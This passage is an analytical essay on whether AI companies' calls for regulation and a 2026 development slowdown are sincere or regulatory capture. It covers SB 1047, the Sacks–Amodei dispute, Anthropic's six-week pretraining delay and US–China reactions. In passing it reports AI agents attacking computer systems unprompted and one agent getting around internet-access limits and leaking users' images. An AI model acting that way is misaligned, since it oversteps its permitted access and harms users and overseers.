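The charge fails for OpenAI and Google, the two largest companies it targeted, because both opposed the bill. But their opposition was self-interested. The bill exempted small developers, and in the earlier compliance example, such an exemption turns a large company's gain into a loss. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead. It may have hoped for a federal law it could shape more easily, but if both supporting and opposing a bill count as signs of capture, neither is evidence of it.

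Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove a new state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred. After they changed the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. This was mild support for a rule that would have cost Anthropic money to follow. Anthropic already had a written safety policy, which made compliance cheaper, but OpenAI and Google had similar policies and still opposed the bill.

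More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged the governor to sign. Those who worked at OpenAI, Google and Meta at the time were contradicting their employers, so their support deserves extra weight.

Some of the bill's backers also had a financial interest. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Critics said he stood to profit from mandatory audits. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. Giving up the shares cost him money and removed the interest critics had complained about, which makes it one of the clearest costly signals in these disputes.

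Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Extending the rules to smaller models would have made the charge of regulatory capture more plausible.

### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

Jack Clark gave the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* at a conference in Berkeley in the autumn of 2025 and published it that October (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light, except that the creatures are real. He expected AI to advance very far and was "deeply afraid" of it. He asked the public to demand information from AI companies about jobs, children's safety and AI systems with unintended goals. He didn't ask for a pause or licenses.

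David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was responding to Clark when he made the "regulatory capture" charge and blamed Anthropic for state AI rules, Pietsch reported. Clark's essay is poor evidence for the charge, since he was asking people to put pressure on companies like his own. Anthropic's record on state laws is better evidence. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back California's SB 53 and that it had opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws.

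Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. A week later, Amodei (2025) gave the company's full answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but couldn't wait for Congress. Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

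The exemption is a better answer to Sacks than the point about customers, which covers startups that build products on Claude but not those that train competing models. Amodei also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which cost it revenue, and called for limits on chip exports to China, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Some observers thought that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", an impression based on years of judging corporate claims as a reporter. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but called its mission hypocritical. Shapira objected that Anthropic benefits from treating safety as a problem while its own work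 makes building AI seem acceptable for anyone.

The people who took sides in public often had a financial stake in an AI company. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, owned a competing AI company.

Sacks and his firm also kept more than 400 stakes in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, called the waivers that allowed this a "sham". Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of other holdings at a cost to himself. He had given up his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he would still gain if lighter regulation helped the companies he remained invested in. Steve Bannon,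 a former Trump strategist who wanted a pause on superintelligence, said that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than the conflicts of interest.

Sacks also had a stake in the dispute as an official, because he was promoting a federal challenge to state AI laws while Clark wanted the public to demand more from AI companies. President Trump signed an order to challenge the state laws in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that companies use the fear of losing a race with China to escape oversight, and quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Opponents of regulation can therefore be accused of fear-mongering, as Sacks accused Anthropic.

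The quarrel damaged Anthropic's relations with the administration, a risk for a company that held a $200 million agreement with the US military. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December Amodei was meeting administration officials to repair relations. A company that cared only about profit might still have taken this risk if it expected to gain enough from state regulation, but SB 53 offered Anthropic little protection from competitors.

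### When interests change

In most of these disputes, people took positions that suited their interests. We would expect this even if everyone were sincere, because people choose jobs and investments that match their beliefs. Someone who fears AI may join a company that emphasizes safety, and someone who believes in open models may work at Meta. A job can also change what a person believes.

A more informative test is whether people said the same thing when their interests were different. Clark recalls that he and Amodei published a post about AI safety in December 2016, more than four years before they co-founded Anthropic. It described a game-playing AI that kept setting its boat on fire to collect points instead of finishing the race. In 2015, when he worked for the Chinese company Baidu, Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Clark and Amodei's concern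 and Ng's doubt both predate the businesses that critics later used to explain them.

OpenAI's position changed. In May 2025, two years after calling for AI licensing, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous. By then OpenAI faced stronger competitors, including Chinese companies that gave their models away, so the new position suited its business. But an administration hostile to regulation had also taken office, and it's unclear from the public record whether Altman no longer believed in licensing or had only changed his strategy.

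## The American dispute over slowing AI in 2026

In September 2026 David Sacks challenged the AI companies calling for a slowdown to slow down themselves, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they wanted regulatory capture. Eleven weeks later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

### From a conditional offer to a dare

Anthropic published its case for a possible joint pause on 4 June, three days after confidentially filing for its share sale. An essay in Lawfare stressed that the offer was unusual because a market leader was saying it would stop developing its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. But Anthropic risked little by making the offer, because no competitor was likely to meet that condition soon.

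The July letter from AI company employees is harder to explain as one company's strategy. More than 1,100 people signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Criminal Law Library Blog. They can't all have expected a slowdown to favor their own employer, and many probably owned shares that would have lost value if growth slowed.

In August Amodei argued in public with Gavin Baker, the investor who thought him sincere but also likely to profit. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) that Amodei wrote a long post on X denying that he was too pessimistic about AI. Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, answered that many industries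 thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't have to end in regulatory capture. But an industry can thrive and still be closed to newcomers, as American air travel was when Stigler wrote about it.

The mood changed in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to.

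Three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them committed to a particular speed. Musk's support was the most surprising, because in May he had helped lead the push against even voluntary vetting of models. But his company trailed the other three and could hope to catch up if they slowed.

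Late that night Sacks replied that the companies should pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop".

It was reasonable to ask for action, but a refusal would have proved little, because a company that sincerely feared AI might still refuse to slow down alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), explained why with illustrative odds. Suppose a careful company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if it stays in the race, but only 60 percent if it leaves the race to others. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely. The weakness of this argument is that every company can believe it is the careful one.

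### Share sales, spending and new models

The timing of Anthropic's share sale is the best evidence for the charge that its warnings were advertising. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Amodei had spent the months before the sale telling the public how powerful AI was becoming.

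Eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay with more detailed demands for regulation. If the company had issued warnings only to sell its shares, it would have had less reason to continue after the sale, though its executives and staff still owned shares and did not want the price to fall.

Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Amodei didn't delay his company's sale, so Altman looks more worried about AI by the test that Karpf applied to Amodei. But OpenAI was spending heavily and may have had other reasons to wait.

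*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that money was the real reason for the slowdown. It said Anthropic and OpenAI were using up investors' money so fast that a joint slowdown would be a relief, and it called their plans for coordination "cartelization". This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had been profitable for two quarters. By August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

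Contracts for computing power weaken the argument further. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, and it would still owe the money if it slowed down. A critic could instead cite the contract as evidence that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down. However, Anthropic could use the capacity to serve customers or study safety, so the contract alone doesn't reveal its plans.

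New releases are better evidence that the companies weren't slowing down. On 9 November, eight weeks after his first essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on an index that combines many tests, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this gain equaled roughly four months of normal progress. OpenAI's newest model roughly matched its score within days.

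Amodei could answer that he had never promised to stop releasing models. He had written that progress would "still seem fast", and a model released in November had probably been in training well before September. But he hadn't said what pace would be too fast, so no release could show that Anthropic was breaking its word.

The charge that the warnings were an election ploy has the least support. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Amodei's first essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, but his more detailed one came almost four weeks after them. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, which Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged.

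Berkowitz raised a more plausible political motive. Members of Congress wanted to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced AI. The companies might avoid harsher limits by volunteering for milder ones. Either this motive or a shared fear of the technology would explain why rivals with such different commercial interests agreed so quickly.

### What the companies wanted in return

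Sacks objected most strongly to the requests that came with the offer to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so competing companies could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wrote that the companies should stop pretending they needed to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. In a Bloomberg interview two days later, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said it felt as if the companies were bargaining with the government over their basic duty to make safe products.

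Sacks was right that a company shouldn't need a favor before making its own product safe, but Amodei was asking for help slowing the whole industry, which no company can do alone. An agreement to slow down does resemble a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products and, as calculated earlier, a joint pause can save them money.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough on its own. As evidence, the subscribers could cite the four chief executives and founders who took the same position in one day. The companies could respond that they released models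 that autumn, which suggests they hadn't agreed to hold anything back. That defense would also support Sacks's suspicion that the talk of slowing down was empty.

The suit also exposed a problem with Sacks's dare. He had written that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but competitors that agreed to this without legal protection would invite more lawsuits. A company could slow down alone without that legal risk, but this is the option it has the least reason to choose. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for a waiver. That is true of testing and security, but less true of a shared limit on the pace of development.

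Amodei eventually answered Sacks directly on liability, with proposals that a company seeking protection from lawsuits and state regulators would not make. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's.

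A leaked draft bill from Anthropic gave a less favorable impression. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Mowshowitz also thinks AI is dangerous and wants it regulated, so he had no wish to discredit the whole project. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have been willing to accept more in private negotiations than Amodei asked for in public. The text it supports in Congress will be better evidence than either document.

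### Letting evaluators in

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic, regardless of what others did, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

Sacks had already accepted part of this idea. In the Bloomberg interview he supported transparency and auditing standards, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. His support deserves some weight because he opposed most of what the companies wanted. On 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which, Amodei wrote, advocated similar steps across the industry. Two weeks earlier President Trump had dismissed the push for a slowdown as political. By October the two sides disagreed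 more about who should inspect AI companies than about whether outsiders should inspect them at all.

Sacks doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as an example. But METR's published work doesn't look like that of an auditor Anthropic controls. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also said Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

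Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions left the public relying on METR's word. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors or decide what they may tell the government, whereas Anthropic chose to let its evaluators in and could presumably change its mind. Amodei has asked for a law requiring access, which would remove that weakness.

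Letting evaluators in is some evidence that Anthropic wouldn't cheat during a joint pause. But it is little evidence of whether the company wants to freeze its lead, because it could do that without breaking the agreement.

### What the six-week delay cost

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. He said the company wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't ready by January.

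Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's sales continued, and Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its existing models stayed available. The company also continued smaller-scale research.

At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $7.5 billion every six weeks. If its next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million in sales. The 10 percent is a guess, and the loss could be much larger if a competitor used those weeks to win over big customers for good.

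Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the company's June valuation of $965 billion, a rise of that size would be worth about $68 billion. If the delay caused even a fiftieth of the rise, shareholders gained more than the company's estimated loss in sales.

We can't tell how much of the rise it caused. Investors may have bought shares because of rumors that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's caution lowered its share price, which would have to happen for the caution to be a costly signal at shareholders' expense.

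The delay probably did even less to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a calculation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic continued its research, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.

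The AI Futures Project wants a much longer halt to AI research and has reason to stress how little six weeks achieves, but it was generous about another of Anthropic's measures. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimated that following this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays were about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

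These estimates measure the benefit to safety, and a signal can hurt its sender without doing any good. But if the research lost only a few days, Anthropic's technical position probably didn't suffer much either.

Outsiders also had difficulty checking the delay because they had never seen the original schedule and couldn't confirm that a training run had been due to start in November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking the company's plans and use of computing power and publishing what they found.

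Anthropic's decision to move staff may be a better signal than the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Any competitor would like to hire these people, and Anthropic loses their work on new models for as long as they are reassigned. It could quietly move them back, though evaluators with employee-like access would probably notice.

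OpenAI had also temporarily suspended training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. The suspension followed several security incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images. Almost any company might stop to fix a fault like that, so the suspension reveals less about OpenAI's motives than a delay without an incident would.

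The six-week delay is weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because the sacrifice was real but probably too small to deter an opportunistic company. Sacks had asked the companies to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return. Anthropic slowed down a little but kept asking. Amodei announced the delay in an essay asking for new laws, and Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

### Statements that investors can sue over

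In an October filing to sell shares, Anthropic also reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that AI-driven progress had reached a threshold in its safety policy. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A securities filing carries more weight than talk without consequences, because a false one can cost the company a lot of money. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over an untrue or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration documents, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses up to the offering price, and this offering raised $81 billion.

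The threat of a lawsuit mainly deters companies from exaggerating good news, though. Shareholders sue when a share price falls, so overstating a technology's abilities is riskier for a company than overstating its dangers. Investors who were warned about a disaster that never happens have usually lost nothing, and lawyers often add warnings to a filing for this reason. The filing therefore makes Anthropic's figures about Claude's coding more believable than the same figures in a blog post, but it adds much less credibility to a prediction of catastrophe.

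The statement about the threshold falls between the two. Investors could read it as a promise of rapid progress, which Anthropic would be wary of exaggerating. But it is an expectation, and courts give companies more room for sincere opinions than for statements of fact. The filing came five days after METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. An outside measurement makes it harder for a company to give investors a very different account, though the timing doesn't prove that METR influenced the filing.

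Going public also means that investors could sue if Amodei knowingly misled them about something as important as the training delay, even in an essay. That risk makes his claim that the delay happened more credible. It doesn't do the same for his promise to be careful in future, because a company can change its plans without having lied about them.

### Choosing a speedometer

Any agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure its speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In *Today's AI safety posts*,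 the software developer Reece (2026) observed that Amodei seemed more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman seemed more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss and perplexity are:

loss = average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

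perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts tokens, so a better model has a lower loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, the same as if it chose at random among eight tokens.

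OpenAI published its own figures to start the process, though Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that this was a real disadvantage. He also quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computers more efficiently.

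Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's scores for overall capability.

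| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior.

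Someone looking for self-interest could find it on both sides. A limit on pretraining would have let OpenAI keep making the kind of gains it made with o1 and o3. Kaplan wanted to track several other measures in addition to loss, and a company can dispute a set of measures more easily than a single number.

But both men also did things that could hurt their own companies. Pachocki released figures that could help his competitors. Kaplan acknowledged evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some recent incidents, and Anthropic itself had thousands of such tasks. One of the measures he wanted to add was how much AI speeds up AI research, which could restrict Anthropic first, given what METR found at the company. Their disagreement was also easier to settle than the one with Sacks, because other researchers can test whether loss misses important progress without judging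 either company's motives.

Kaplan's first and third objections also apply to Anthropic's delay, which held back only pretraining. If a model can improve as much as o3 did over GPT-4o with no change in loss, a company can make a lot of progress in six weeks without starting a new pretraining run. Moving staff away from reinforcement learning only partly solves this problem.

The loss figures are also hard to compare, as Pachocki conceded. OpenAI had measured its loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. An independent evaluator could fix this by testing every company's pretrained models on the same unpublished text and scoring them per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. The scores would still not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

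On 6 December, Lorica (2026) argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two questions deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures: what share of model development AI itself carries out, and whether human monitoring of these systems is improving. Outsiders can't answer either question from a published loss curve, so they would need the kind of access Anthropic has promised its evaluators.

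## How Beijing and Washington read each other's proposals on AI

Less than two weeks before President Xi Jinping was due to meet President Donald Trump, Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development and urged Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. American critics of his September essay mostly asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze its lead over other companies, while Chinese critics asked whether it wanted to freeze America's lead over China.

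### Officials, state media and scholars

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) also quotes his call for everyone to develop AI openly. In those remarks, Guo neither rejected a slowdown nor mentioned Anthropic's profits.

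China's commerce ministry made a harsher charge, that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". It was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they trained their own models on the outputs. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the remark to 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presented it as a reply to Amodei, which made the government's reaction to the essay look angrier than it was.

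Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, went much further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editors thought the essay's real purpose was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global AI governance. They still acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI, but argued that excluding China would make it more likely.

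The scholars Global Times interviewed focused on money. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from fast-improving Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company whose technology seems to decide a nation's future becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. In the newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the front-runners of turning short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Global Times chose whom to quote, so these interviews are a poor guide to what Chinese experts think in general.

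A Global Times article quoted David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and cited George Stigler's theory of it. Global Times was partly repeating Sacks, so the accusations from Beijing and Washington are not fully independent, though someone who hears both may think that one confirms the other.

### Why the plan looked like containment

Amodei proposed three steps, which he said needn't happen strictly in order. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and, in the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, "to the extent this is possible". Stan reported that Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban through smuggling or data centers abroad. Amodei expected these measures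 to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thought AI would matter most geopolitically.

Chinese officials therefore didn't have to guess at a hidden motive. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, cited in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), said Beijing found it ironic that Washington was asking for cooperation while restricting the computing power that cooperation would require. Some Western analysts were uneasy too. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wanted people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

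Yet Amodei's openness weakens the charge that safety was a disguise for containment. Anthropic had argued for containment on its own merits long before it proposed a slowdown. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), who led the company's national security policy, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper urging the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party "to catch up". Because Anthropic already campaigned publicly for chip controls, it had no need to hide them behind a slowdown, and adding a slowdown made it harder to win Trump's support for the package.

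Chinese newspapers also seem to have objected more to efforts to contain China than to warnings about AI's dangers. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the May paper for advising Washington to slow China down. But when three Anthropic researchers warned in September that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, Global Times reported the warning without sneering at it (translated in Cowhig, 2026). That was two days before Amodei's essay. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chief executive whose rivals have just endorsed him is more likely to be attacked than three researchers.

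### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei combines the two policies because, he argues, a country without a lead can't slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and each country normally makes one month's progress every month. The table shows the lead after two years at different speeds.

| American pace | Chinese pace | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
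| Normal | Normal | 12 months |
| Half | Normal | None |
| Half | Three quarters | 6 months |
| Half | Half | 12 months |
| Half | One quarter | 18 months |

If chip controls slow China, American companies have more time to be careful. Anthropic made a similar argument in its May paper. According to gu-log's (2026) summary, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would give democracies time to set norms for AI and more leverage in safety talks with Chinese experts.

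The same table shows why China objects. In the last three rows, China bears part of the burden of America's caution because it ends up behind where it would otherwise have been, and nobody has asked for its consent.

A rival considering a joint slowdown needs assurance that the United States would keep to the agreement and that it wouldn't use its advantage to dominate others afterwards. Promising to stay ahead does little harm to the first assurance, since a leader satisfied with its position has less reason to cheat, but it badly damages the second. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that America couldn't simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted.

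In the model by Roussel and colleagues, winning the race safely is worth 1, and a follower with a 27 percent chance of winning will keep to a joint pause only if the harm it would suffer from losing control of AI is at least 2.8. On the same assumptions, a follower with a 10 percent chance would need that harm to be about 3.7. The leader, with a 90 percent chance, would keep to the pause even if losing control did it no harm beyond the loss of the victory. A wider lead therefore makes a pause more attractive to the leader but less attractive to the follower, whose agreement is harder to get.

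But giving China all the chips it wants could make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's example, no pause can hold if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, because inspectors would have too little time to catch a secret program. The proposers can therefore fairly say that chip controls serve a purpose besides American dominance. No one knows whether any gap in computing power is both wide enough to deter cheating and narrow enough for China to accept.

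Amodei was also addressing both Washington, which wouldn't back a slowdown that gave up the US lead, and Beijing, which wouldn't welcome one designed to widen it. Leaving the sentence about widening the lead out of the essay wouldn't have hidden that aim, given Anthropic's earlier publications.

A government could make a better offer by tying export controls to the agreement. It could promise not to tighten them while China kept to a verified slowdown, or sell chips in small batches and stop if inspectors found secret training. Beijing would gain something from cooperating, and Washington would risk only one batch at a time. Amodei couldn't have made that offer, because a company has no power over export controls.

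### The claim that slowing helps China

Global Times described the plan as a weapon against China, while some Western critics called it a gift. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instinct that "whoever wins" the AI race wins. Trump had made that argument on 13 September, when he said that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. The South Korean news site iNews24 also reported him as saying that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers that would please no country except China.

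Other US officials made the argument more soberly. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead.

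The critics who call the plan a gift to China are right about a slowdown by America alone. In the table, halving the American pace while China carries on as normal uses up a 12-month lead in two years. But Amodei had proposed pacing together with chip controls. If the controls slow China less than pacing slows America, the critics are still right. If they slow China more, Global Times is right that the plan would set China further back. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much the plan would slow each country, which researchers could try to estimate.

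American officials also weaken their own case against a pause when they accuse Chinese companies of copying. If much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, and they would slow down too. The American lead would then shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

Trump's decisions don't fit a single-minded wish to stay ahead either. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, which Amodei's rule would have forbidden. Chinese commentators who treated the essay as American policy were therefore mistaken, since Trump had rejected the slowdown and had been less strict about chips than Anthropic wanted.

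The experts Qi interviewed said that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials opposing one shared the goal of containing China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, added that no company would actually slow down. But, as with the capture charge over SB 1047, neither position is evidence for an accusation that fits both. Ma's prediction is more useful because later events could test it, and Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is modest evidence against it.

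### How Washington reads Chinese proposals

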